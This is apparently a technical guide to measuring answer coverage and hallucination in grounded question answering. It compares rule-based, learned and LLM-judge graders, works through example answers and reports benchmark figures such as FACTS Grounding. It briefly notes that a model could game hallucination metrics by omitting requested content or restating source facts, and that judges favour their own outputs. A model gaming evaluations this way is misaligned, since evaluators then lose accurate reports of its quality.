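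*Containment* gives 1 if the gold answer appears in the response as an unbroken string, regardless of any extra words around it. It still gives 0 for small variations, such as "John F Kennedy" when the gold answer is "John Kennedy". *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) also accepts any answer with a token F1 of at least 0.8 against one of the reference answers. "John F Kennedy" then passes with exactly 0.8, but "John F Kennedy was the president" scores 0.57 and fails.

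Containment also ignores negation. Tran (2026) points out in *Not One Belief* that it credits the answer "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the gold answer is Edward Hopper. In one of Tran's experiments, the model Mistral-7B answered wrongly twice, and a simulated user then showed it the gold answer as a retrieved note. Containment scored the model's next replies as correct on 71% of 139 questions, but the figure fell to 25% when another language model judged the full replies, because Mistral often repeated the gold answer without endorsing it. The same can happen in any conversation where the gold answer has already come up, including when the system asks, "Do you mean tennis or golf?"

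Some smaller faults are easy to prevent:

- **Match whole words.** Otherwise the gold answer "2" will match "2023".
- **Don't use containment for yes-or-no questions.** The gold answer "no" appears in "There is no doubt that they are."
- **Check only whether the answer contains the gold answer.** Tran's rule also works in reverse, so it would accept "1939" for "August 25, 1939".
- **Cut off text after the end of the answer.** Llama-3-8B failed to stop in Tran's setup and ran on into another turn. Removing the extra text changed 9% to 19% of the labels on its second replies, because the rule had missed answers that ran straight into the next turn's header.

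### Compare meanings with a trained model

Learned equivalence models predict whether two answers mean the same thing. BEM is a version of the language model BERT trained for this task, and PEDANTS is a classifier based on the rules of quiz competitions. Both run on an ordinary computer, so there is no charge per answer.

Adlakha and colleagues measured how closely each method's scores followed human judgments, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. Simple word recall reached 0.63, BEM 0.54, and BERTScore, which measures general similarity, 0.37. When the gold answer was "yes, that is correct", BERTScore gave the response "no" a slightly higher score (0.815) than "yes" (0.806).

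Another approach uses natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one statement follows from another. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva et al., 2026) turns the question and each answer into a full statement, then tests the inference in both directions. Coverage only requires the gold statement to follow from the model's statement.

The CAP metric gives 85% of the weight to whether the model's statement follows from the gold answer, and only 15% to whether the gold answer follows from the model's statement. A neutral result in either direction earns 0.3 of the credit. If the inference model gave its chosen label a probability of 1 each time, "Golf, first held in 1895" would score 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405, while an answer with only half of a two-part gold answer would score 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. CAP therefore doesn't measure coverage, although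 it ranked answers by quality much better than the older metrics in the same study.

### Show a judge the gold answer

A language model used as a judge can recognize both paraphrases and negations. In Adlakha and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's scores correlated most closely with human judgments, at 0.70. However, a judge's scores depend on the criteria in its prompt, and many prompts include criteria besides coverage.

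In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) told a judge to give 0 to any answer that is not "completely accurate and sufficient" and to consider extra details. If the gold answer is "Golf", the answer "Golf, held in New York" can fail under that prompt because of the city, so hallucinations also affect the coverage score. *KVFocus* (2026) allows extra information unless it conflicts with the gold answer. This is closer to measuring coverage, because New York doesn't conflict with "Golf".

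In their coverage prompt, Zhang and colleagues ask the judge first whether the model's answer is "consistent with the gold answer" and then whether it covers the gold answer. These are different tests, since "a ball sport" is consistent with the gold answer "Golf" but doesn't cover it. The prompt also leaves out the user's question, so the judge can't always tell which part of a long answer responds to it.

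A better prompt would include the question, any clarification from the user, and the gold answer with its aliases. The judge would decide whether the response gives everything in the gold answer as its reply to the question, ignoring additions unless they withdraw or contradict a gold value.

### Show the judge retrieved facts as well

A judge that sees only the gold answer will reject a correct answer that the dataset's list omits. To reduce these errors, Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, which works as follows:

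1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question alone, then condenses the results into a short note. It never sees the answer, so it can't look for evidence to fit it.
2. The judge receives the question, the reference answers, the note and the model's answer. It fills in a form that records whether the answer commits to one candidate, how it compares with the references, what the note says about it, and whether it contains a serious error.
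3. A program turns the form into a score. A match with a reference earns 1. Without a match, the program gives 1 if the note supports the answer and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the score depends on how close the answer is to a reference or on the judge's own knowledge. A serious error cuts the score to a quarter.

The judge's own estimate that the answer is correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

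For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the dataset's references list Cleveland, which is out of date, and the model answered Columbus. The judge given only the references scored the answer 0, while FactForm scored it 1 because the Wikipedia note supported it.

That verdict is correct for a test of general knowledge, but wrong for grounded question answering if the supplied passage says Cleveland. An evaluator can keep Feng and colleagues' design but replace the Wikipedia note with the gold grounding. The judge could then accept valid wordings missing from the alias list without rewarding facts recalled from memory.

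### Combine a rule with a judge

In the 2024 version of MixAlign, Zhang and colleagues combined two methods to save money. A program first checked whether the gold answer appeared in the response and, if it did, set coverage to 1. GPT-4 scored only the remaining responses, using a prompt in the style of G-Eval, a framework for scoring text with a language model.

The order matters because the judge can only add correct answers to those the rule has accepted. If the gold answer is "golf", the rule accepts "Not golf; it is tennis" because it contains "golf". A better judge wouldn't fix this error because the judge never reads that answer.

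*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses the same order for search questions, but its first step is exact match. This is much safer, because an answer identical to the gold answer is rarely wrong. The judge then grades all the other answers, including any that contain negations or hedges.

Containment now saves little money compared with a judge. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer to run a judge twice with the gold answer. At that price, judging all 1,173 questions in the MixAlign dataset would cost less than a dollar. Containment is still useful as a cross-check, since someone can read the answers where it and the judge disagree. Answers that contain the gold answer but that the judge fails are often negations or hedges, while answers that the judge passes without the gold answer may indicate a missing alias.

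### Score the seven answers

This table applies the methods to the seven answers from the first section. The last column gives the verdict that follows from the definition.

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Golf" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: "Tennis" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: "Golf, held in New York" | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| D: "I cannot tell which event you mean" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, abstention |
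| E: "Tennis or golf" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Depends on policy |
| F: "Not golf; it is tennis" | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| G: "Golf, first held in 1895" | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

If its judge rejects B and D, the MixAlign procedure gives the same results as containment: coverage of 5 out of 7, when the correct figure is 3 or 4.

D scores 0 because it doesn't give the gold answer, but the evaluator should record it as an abstention. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) labels such responses "not attempted". It isn't always clear whether a response is an abstention. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, graded each response ten times and read those on which the judge's grades varied most. Some were soft refusals. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show gives no exact number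 but that it was clearly a long time.

E is harder to score. Taken literally, the formula gives it 1 because {tennis, golf} includes {golf}. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* counts an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the correct one, so E could also pass. The prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) allows hedging only if the response includes the whole gold answer and nothing incorrect. It would accept "Golf, I think" but probably not E. FactForm gives 0.25 to an answer that offers several candidates without choosing one.

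For a question with one intended answer, E should score 0. Otherwise, a system could get perfect coverage by listing every value in the table. But "Golf in Los Angeles, tennis in New York" should score 1 because it matches each answer to its event. A workable test is whether a person who knows what they meant could find the answer in the reply without guessing. The judge's prompt needs to include whatever policy is chosen, preferably with E as an example.

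### How often each method is wrong

Feng and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison of these methods. They drew 998 answers, one per question, from EVOUNA, a collection of responses by five older systems, including GPT-4 and FiD, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They hadn't used any of these answers to develop FactForm, and they scored them all before anyone labeled them.

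People then labeled 400 of the answers. These were all 167 on which FactForm differed from at least one of three judges that saw only the references, and 233 chosen at random from the rest. Feng and colleagues weighted the results to correct for oversampling the answers on which FactForm and the judges differed. Two annotators looked up the facts for each answer without seeing the references, and a third settled their 44 disagreements. They found 272 correct answers and 112 incorrect ones, and set aside 16 that were abstentions or that nobody could decide.

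*Strict error* is the average credit a method withholds from correct answers, and *lenient error* is the average credit it gives to incorrect ones. For a method that gives only 0 or 1, these are the shares of correct and incorrect answers it misgrades. The last column shows the score a system would receive if 60% of its answers were correct.

| Method | Strict error | Lenient error | Score for a system that is right 60% of the time |
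|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 11% |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 23% |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 45% |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 67% |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 63% |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 53% |
| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 52% |
| Judge, yes or no | 0.198 | 0.027 | 49% |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 58% |

The last column comes from this formula:

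measured score = 0.6 × (1 − strict error) + 0.4 × lenient error

For containment, this is 0.6 × 0.716 + 0.4 × 0.058 = 0.453. For this system, the yes-or-no judge gives 0.492, about four percentage points higher. Exact match gives less than a fifth of the true rate.

A method can come close to the true score of 60% even if it grades many answers wrongly. PEDANTS gives 63% because its errors nearly cancel out. Out of 100 answers, it withholds about 10 points from correct ones and gives about 13 to incorrect ones. At the same error rates, it would report 78% for a system that is right 90% of the time.

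Scoring errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. If a second system is right 70% of the time, the true gap is 10 points. Exact match would show a gap of 1.7 points, containment 6.6 and the yes-or-no judge 7.8, assuming each method makes errors at the same rate for both systems. That assumption often fails, as it did when exact match ranked FiD above GPT-3.5, whose answers were longer.

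The table also shows that MixAlign's order raises the lenient error. A procedure that accepts everything containment accepts has a lenient error of at least 0.058, about twice that of the yes-or-no judge alone, but its strict error can't be higher than the judge's. If exact match replaced containment as the first step, that step would add at most 0.010 to the lenient error.

These figures won't transfer directly to another dataset. EVOUNA's labels mark about half of the 998 answers as incorrect, a larger share than a good system would produce. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, so the sample has many correct answers that don't match the references. This raises the strict error of every method that relies on references alone.

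The answers were also fairly wordy. In an earlier pilot, Feng and colleagues told the models to give only a concise answer. Exact match then rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%), about half the rate in the main test. Containment rejected 19 of them (17%) and accepted 2 of 26 wrong ones. Asking for short answers makes coverage easier to score but removes much of the text in which a model might hallucinate, so it suits tests that measure only coverage.

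FactForm's advantage comes from answers that the references wrongly reject. On answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the yes-or-no judge did better, averaging 0.192 across strict and lenient error, against 0.244 for FactForm. FactForm also costs about four times as much, and its advantage depended on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's average error on the answers that every judge scored was 0.071, compared with about 0.05 for the simpler judges, though this difference could be due to chance. For a dataset with complete gold answers, a judge that sees the question and the gold answer is the better choice. Evaluators still have to measure its error rates on their own data, as a later section explains.

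### Gold answers with several parts or several names

Many datasets store a list of gold answers without marking whether the entries are alternatives or parts of one answer. Adlakha and colleagues give the example of a Natural Questions item where the task is to name all the states in the Northeast. The dataset stores nine states as nine separate reference answers, and the usual scoring rule keeps only the score for the best-matching reference. The answer "Maine" would get full marks by exact match, while GPT-3.5's answer, which listed all nine states, got an F1 of 0.20.

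It helps to store the gold answer as a set of parts, each with its own list of aliases. Coverage is then 1 if the response gives at least one alias for every part. An evaluator who uses containment should search for each part separately, since a model may list the parts in a different order.

One way to handle a valid alias that isn't on the list is to let the judge accept it. The prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, for instance, accepts "Hyong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". The other way is to keep the judge strict and add missing answers to the list. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge for teaching early reading, takes a majority vote of three judges from different companies and tells them to accept only differences in capitalization, hyphens and spacing. Its developers found missing answers when many models kept giving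 the same unlisted synonym. The strict approach suits questions that test exact terms. A tolerant judge is better for most grounded question answering, but it is still worth checking for rejected answers that many models repeat.

An answer that is more specific than the gold answer covers it if the two are consistent, so "August 25, 1939" covers "1939", but a broader answer doesn't cover it. For example, one EVOUNA question asks where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and the references give Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. The answer "Melbourne" is true, and Feng and colleagues' annotators accepted it, but it doesn't cover the gold answer because it leaves out the suburb. If the question needs only the broader answer, the gold answer is too specific and should be changed. Haas and colleagues corrected dates this way in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

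### Numbers and units

Numeric answers are hard for both rules and judges to grade. SimpleQA's original prompt told the judge that an answer must be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer, so 115k and 124k both match 120k, but 113k doesn't. Haas and colleagues replaced this instruction with an acceptable range for each question. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the gold answer is 33.7738 and the range is 33.7586 to 33.8022. After they added these ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

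A single percentage tolerance for all questions is simpler but less reliable. *Grading the Grader* (2026) uses a tolerance of 3% for data analysis results, where small differences in method can change the last digits. Applied to the year 2023, the same tolerance would accept anything from 1963 to 2083. Dates, counts of small groups and identification numbers should match exactly.

Scoring also has to account for signs, units and precision. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) found problems with all three in the official grader for MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports. The repaired grader keeps the sign, so a loss can't match a profit of the same size. It accepts a different unit if the report supports the conversion, and extra decimal places if they are correct. If the question specifies a precision, the answer must match it.

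A program is safer than a judge for these comparisons. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) found in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that their language model was not good enough at comparing quantities in different units, so they gave it a conversion tool.

### Partial credit

Under the binary definition, an answer with four of five parts scores 0, the same as an answer with none. This problem gets worse as gold answers get longer. If a model gets each of five parts right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time.

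The most direct alternative is to report the fraction of parts that the answer covers. Dejl and colleagues calculate it by dividing the number of covered statements by the total number of covered and missing statements. In the example above, the average would be 90%. Dejl and colleagues tried several ways to find the missing statements, and a single prompt asking a language model to list them worked surprisingly well compared with more elaborate procedures.

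Other evaluators use a short scale. *NitiBench* (2025), by Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues, scores answers to questions about Thai law as 100 for full coverage, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for none. People scored 150 answers about tax cases and found full coverage in 54, partial coverage in 47 and none in 49. The average score is 51.7, but only 36% of the answers have full coverage, so a coverage figure means little unless the evaluator says which scale it uses.

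The middle score is also the hardest to assign consistently. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared a GPT-4o judge with people on those 150 answers and on 200 about general financial law. The judge and the people disagreed on 49 answers, and in 42 of those cases one of them had chosen 50. If 50 and 0 both count as failures, agreement on the tax cases rises from 83% to 91%. (They had adjusted the judge's prompt on these same answers, so agreement on new ones may be lower.)

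An evaluator who collects three labels and later reduces them to two has to decide how to count "partial". In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) counted partial coverage as correct when they checked whether summaries covered particular points from a set of documents. The choice changed their results by less than 5% for news articles but by about 30% for conversations. The definition of coverage used here requires counting partial coverage as not covered.

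Scales that measure overall quality can also rank answers differently from coverage. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes, from exact to contradictory, and place a complete answer with a false addition below one that is merely incomplete. Binary coverage gives the complete answer 1 and the incomplete one 0, while the hallucination metric accounts for the false addition. If the coverage scale also penalized the addition, the two metrics would count the same mistake twice.

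The binary score is enough for short gold answers with one part. For longer ones, the evaluator should save a verdict for each part and report both the share of answers with full coverage and the average fraction covered. Saving the verdicts lets the evaluator calculate either figure later without rerunning the judge.

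## Score hallucination against the grounding

The hallucination metric uses the same sets of values as coverage but compares them with different material. Let V(*a*) be the values in the model's answer, V(*q*) the values in the question and V(*G*) the values in the gold grounding. The 2023 definition is then:

hallucination = 1 if V(*a*) ⊈ V(*q*) ∪ V(*G*), and 0 otherwise.

An answer scores 1 if it contains any value that appears in neither the question nor the gold grounding. For the America Open question, V(*q*) is {America Open} and V(*G*) is {Los Angeles, U.S. Open, 2023, golf}. "The America Open is a golf event" scores 0 because the name is in V(*q*) and the sport is in V(*G*). "Golf, held in New York" scores 1 because New York is in neither set.

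### Compare the values

An evaluator can apply the formula in four steps:

1. List the values that the answer asserts.
2. Put all the values in one format, so that "L.A." matches "Los Angeles".
3. Cross out each value that also appears in the question or the reference rows.
4. Score 1 if any value is left.

A language model can do the first step with a prompt that is easy to adapt from MixAlign. Zhang and colleagues use the prompt to find the conditions in a user's question. It lists the table's columns (City, Event, Sport, Year), and for each one the model has to write any related phrase from the question, or "None" if it isn't confident. An evaluator can give the same instructions with the answer in place of the question.

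The next table scores the seven answers by value matching, first against the Los Angeles row and then against both rows. The last column gives the verdict of a person who reads both rows carefully. As before, the user has not yet named a city.

| Answer | Values asserted | Matching, gold row | Matching, both rows | Careful reading, both rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Golf" | golf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
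| B: "Tennis" | tennis | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: "Golf, held in New York" | golf, New York | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: "I cannot tell which event you mean" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: "Tennis or golf" | tennis, golf | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F: "Not golf; it is tennis" | tennis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G: "Golf, first held in 1895" | golf, 1895 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hallucination rate for these answers is 71% in the first scoring column, 14% in the second and 43% in the third.

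With both rows as the reference, value matching flags only G. It misses C because "golf" and "New York" both occur in the table, although in different rows. It also misses the fault in F, because a list of values can't represent negation. The New York row supports "tennis", but nothing supports the statement that the sport isn't golf, and the Los Angeles row contradicts it.

One fix is to require all the values in an answer to come from the same row. This catches C, but it also rejects "Golf in Los Angeles, tennis in New York", which reports the table correctly. It would also reject most multi-hop answers, since they combine facts from different places.

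Value matching can also miss an addition that fits none of the columns. If a model answers "Golf, and the crowd was unusually small", a prompt limited to city, event, sport and year will return nothing about the crowd. The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it suits short answers from a single row. For anything longer, the evaluator needs to check what the answer says about each value.

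### Tell the judge which text takes precedence

In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced the formula with a GPT-4 judge. The judge's prompt defines the reference as the question, both table rows and the gold answer.

This leaves B's score undecided. The New York row in the context supports "Tennis", but the gold answer is "Golf". B will score 0 if the judge looks for support anywhere in the three texts, and 1 if it requires the answer to agree with all of them. The paper's main text describes the metric differently, as a check for inconsistency with "the input context", which B would pass.

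The published results suggest that GPT-4 usually flagged answers like B. For questions with structural mismatches, MixAlign's coverage was 62.22% and its hallucination rate was 33.57%, a total of about 96%. For the other three kinds of mismatch, the totals were between 97% and 99%. If GPT-4 had not flagged most answers taken from the wrong row, those answers would have counted in neither rate, and the totals would probably be well below 100%. This evidence is only indirect, because answers like C count in both rates and push the totals up.

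Two papers can therefore report a "hallucination rate" for the same system but measure different things, because one may count every wrong-row answer as a hallucination while the other counts none of them.

If an evaluation uses all the supplied material as its reference, the simplest solution is to leave the gold answer out of the hallucination prompt, since the coverage judge has already compared the answer with it. The evaluator should also send every answer to the hallucination judge, even those a containment rule has already accepted for coverage, because C and G both contain the gold answer.

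### Ask for one verdict on the whole answer

The most direct way to use a judge is to show it the complete response and ask for a single verdict. Jacovi and colleagues tried such a prompt for FACTS Grounding. It gives the judge the user's request, the document and the response, and defines "Inaccurate" to include statements that contradict the document and statements the judge can't verify from it.

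For the America Open question, the prompt could read:

> Below are a question, any clarification from the user, the source material and an answer. Use the question and the clarification to work out what the answer means. Then decide whether the source material supports every factual statement in the answer. Do not use your own knowledge. If the source material contradicts or does not contain some detail, quote that detail and reply "unsupported". Otherwise, reply "supported".

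The program converts "unsupported" to 1 and "supported" to 0. A judge that follows this prompt should catch C, because no row lists a golf event in New York, and F, because of the denial. It should also catch G.

This method needs only one call per answer, and the judge sees each statement in context. However, the judge can easily overlook one wrong date in a long, otherwise correct answer. Asking the judge for a quotation helps and gives the evaluator something to check when a verdict looks wrong.

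Jacovi and colleagues also tried a compromise that makes the judge consider every sentence in a single call. The judge copies out each sentence of the response, labels it accurate or inaccurate, and then gives a final verdict. Under the prompt's instructions, one inaccurate sentence makes the whole response inaccurate.

### Split the answer into claims

A more thorough method checks each claim on its own:

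1. Split the answer into claims that make sense without the rest of the answer.
2. Compare each claim with the reference material and label it.
3. Score the answer 1 if any claim lacks support, and 0 otherwise.

The first step, splitting a response into claims, can hide a hallucination. Suppose a program splits C into "The America Open is a golf event" and "The America Open was held in New York". The Los Angeles row supports the first claim and the New York row supports the second, so C passes. Value matching fails in the same way. The second claim should be "The America Open golf event was held in New York", which neither row supports. A splitting prompt should therefore tell the model to keep any detail that identifies what a claim is about, even if the claims become longer and repeat one another.

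Sentences are easier to separate than claims, and Jacovi and colleagues use them in their most detailed prompts. The judge assigns each sentence one of four labels, gives a short reason and, where relevant, quotes an excerpt from the document. The prompt illustrates the labels with a text that says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits.

| Sentence in the response | Label | Reason |
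|---|---|---|
| "Apples are red." | Supported | The text says so |
| "Bananas are green." | Contradictory | The text says they are yellow |
| "Bananas are cheaper than apples." | Unsupported | The text doesn't mention prices |
| "Enjoy your fruit!" | No attribution needed | The sentence makes no factual claim |

An answer scores 1 on the hallucination metric if any sentence is contradictory or unsupported. The last label also covers opinions, questions and disclaimers, so it applies to D. However, some factual claims can be mistaken for opinions. "The Los Angeles event is the better of the two" is an opinion, but "Most fans prefer the Los Angeles event" is a factual claim that the table doesn't support.

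#### Use a judge for each claim

The judge can label all the sentences in one reply, or the program can make a separate call for each. When Jacovi and colleagues use separate calls, they include the whole response in every prompt so the judge can tell what "it" or "that year" refers to.

They also tried a second check after the judge has labeled the sentences. The program sends each sentence to a language model with the excerpt the judge quoted, and asks whether the excerpt supports the sentence, yes or no. This can catch cases where the judge labels a sentence as supported but quotes something irrelevant. It can also reject a good answer if the excerpt is too short. For example, the multi-hop question about the currency used where Billy Giles died needs three facts, so quoting only the last one doesn't support the answer. The stricter of the two labeling prompts addresses this by telling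 the judge to join several excerpts when a sentence needs them.

#### Use an entailment model

A natural language inference model can replace the judge. The grounding is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The program counts the claim as supported only if the model predicts that the claim follows from the grounding. These models are small and need little compute.

Jacovi and colleagues note that specialized classifiers for this task either accept only short texts or can't do the reasoning it requires. A common way around the length limit is to split a document into passages, test the claim against each one and keep the best score. But no single passage supports the complete claim in the Giles question, so this method would mark a correct answer as a hallucination. For multi-hop questions, the premise needs to contain the passages for all the hops.

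An entailment model may also treat hedges differently than value matching does. "Tennis or golf" follows logically from a row that says "golf", so the model could pass E even with the Los Angeles row as the only reference. That is reasonable for the hallucination metric, since coverage already penalizes E for not choosing.

#### Report a share instead of a yes or no

RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, also splits an answer into claims and asks a language model whether the supplied context supports each one. It then calculates a *faithfulness* score:

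faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

C and G each have one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so each has a faithfulness score of 0.5. The binary hallucination metric is 0 if faithfulness is exactly 1, and 1 if it is any lower. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 has a faithfulness score of 0.95, but it still counts as a hallucination.

The share depends on how the program splits the answer. If it treats C as one sentence instead of two claims, faithfulness falls from 0.5 to 0. A model can also raise its share by restating facts from the grounding. The binary score stays the same in both cases if the checks are correct, so it is easier to compare between evaluations that split answers differently.

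### Allow for the length of the answer

The binary score has a serious drawback of its own, which is that it penalizes long answers. If each claim has a probability *p* of lacking support, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table shows this chance for a careful model, with *p* = 0.5%, and a less careful one, with *p* = 2%.

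| Claims in the answer | Careful model (0.5% per claim) | Less careful model (2% per claim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 63.6% |

With 20 claims per answer, the less careful model hallucinates in a third of its answers even though 98% of its claims have support. Differences in answer length can also reverse the ranking of the two models. If the careful model writes 50 claims per answer and the other writes 10, the careful one hallucinates in 22.2% of its answers and the other in 18.3%, even though the careful one makes a quarter as many errors per claim.

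Errors by the judge add up in the same way. Suppose a model never hallucinates, but the judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims. With 20 claims per answer, the measured hallucination rate is again about 33%, all of it due to judge error. Claim-by-claim checking therefore needs a much lower error rate per verdict than whole-answer checking does.

In practice, errors are correlated. A model that reads the wrong row will often get several claims wrong at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. As an extreme case, suppose the 20 claims form five groups of four, and all the claims in a group are right or wrong together. The chance of at least one error falls from 33.2% to 9.6%, although the share of unsupported claims is still 2%. The formula shows the direction of the effect but is not useful for predicting a real system's rate.

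To control for length, evaluators usually ask every system for answers of about the same length, and report the average number of claims and the share that lack support alongside the binary rate. If lengths still differ, they can compare the systems separately on short and long answers. Rewarding short answers would be a mistake, because a model could then lower its hallucination rate by leaving out most of what the user asked for.

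### How FACTS Grounding handles long documents

FACTS Grounding applies the whole-answer rule to long responses and includes a check against this kind of evasion. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it in December 2024 with 1,719 examples. Jacovi and colleagues published 860 and kept 859 private so developers couldn't tune their models to the full test.

Each example has a document, a user request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents come from the web and cover fields such as finance, medicine, law, retail and technology. They average about 2,500 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a word), and the longest have 32,000. People wrote the requests, which are for answers, summaries or rewritten text. One user describes a visit to New York and asks how window-washing robots work and what will happen to human window washers. Another, with a legal text about medical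 marijuana, asks only "What did the first circuit conclude?"

Models may well have seen some of these documents in training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the requests are new and the test measures whether a response sticks to the document. Their argument is fair when applied to a hallucination test. A model that knows the subject well could even score lower if it adds facts that aren't in the document.

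#### The check against evasive answers

FACTS Grounding has no gold answers, so it can't measure coverage. Instead, judges decide whether each response is *eligible*, meaning that it adequately addresses the request. A reply like the one about third-quarter revenue is ineligible because it is too vague to answer the question, even though the document supports it.

Under the eligibility prompt, the judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, and compares how well the response and a baseline response follow them. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. In the original benchmark, a response was ineligible only if all three judges found major issues. Counting ineligible responses as inaccurate lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

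Eligibility is a much weaker requirement than coverage. A detailed answer about the wrong event could be eligible and fully grounded, as "Tennis" is when both rows count as support. Subtracting a FACTS score from 100 doesn't give the hallucination rate, because the remainder also includes evasive responses. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the judges found unsupported claims in 14.2% of responses on average, and the eligibility check disqualified a further 2.9%.

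#### Several judges

The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, each with the prompt that best matched human labels in a preliminary test. Jacovi and colleagues calculated the percentage of responses each judge accepted, then averaged the three percentages.

The judges differed greatly in how strict they were. On the public examples, before disqualifications, the Gemini judge accepted 70.8% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, while the Claude judge accepted 63.1% of the same responses and the GPT-4o judge accepted 50.2%. This gap of about 20 points is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the nine models, whose averages ranged from 62.1% to 85.8%. A hallucination rate from a single judge is therefore of little use for comparing systems unless the same judge scored all of them.

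Models also rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Using judges from several companies spreads this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Second version and latest scores

Google DeepMind announced the FACTS Benchmark Suite on December 9, 2025, with a new version of the grounding test and three other tests. On its *Evals* page, Google DeepMind describes the new version as a replacement for the original benchmark. Cheng and colleagues explain that the new version keeps the same documents and requests but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different grounding prompt.

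The table shows scores for eight of the 15 models tested. The last column gives each model's accuracy on another test in the suite, in which models answer factual questions without documents or search.

| Model | Grounding, version 2 | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
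| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Answering more questions from memory doesn't guarantee better grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than a third of the questions from memory but came second on grounding, while o3 answered far more from memory and scored about half as high on grounding. Newer models weren't always better either. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

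The models in second and third place are also the two judges. Both scored within a point of Gemini 3 Pro, and each score has a margin of error of about two points, so even a small bias toward their own responses could have changed the order.

These models can have low percentages even if they invented only a small part of what they wrote. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses each contained 20 claims, errors were independent, and no responses were disqualified, a score of 74.2% would mean that only about 1.5% of claims had unsupported content.

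Scores from the two versions are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, a third-party leaderboard, lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost certainly from the first version. Their scores in the second version are about 14 and 15 points lower on the same requests. The preview may have differed from the final Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the stricter judging probably explains most of the drop.

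In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's top score from the previous December.

Public FACTS scores for later models are scarce. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, gives results for coding, computer use, chart reading and long inputs, but not for FACTS.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a more recent result, from November, for a Google model that was then unreleased. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge without giving the model a document to answer from. It measures wrong answers to factual questions, not whether Gemini 4 Carbon sticks to the material it receives. It is therefore not comparable with GPT-5.2's failure rate of about 24% on FACTS Grounding, and the gap between the two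 figures is not evidence of better grounding.

### Decide how to treat true additions

G is correct about the sport, and the golf tournament did begin in 1895, but neither row contains that date. Researchers often call an addition like this an *extrinsic* hallucination, meaning that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source.

Counting true additions as hallucinations can change the hallucination rate considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' test with only the gold grounding, two of the three hallucinations were true additions. Excluding them would cut the rate from about 1.6% to about 0.5%.

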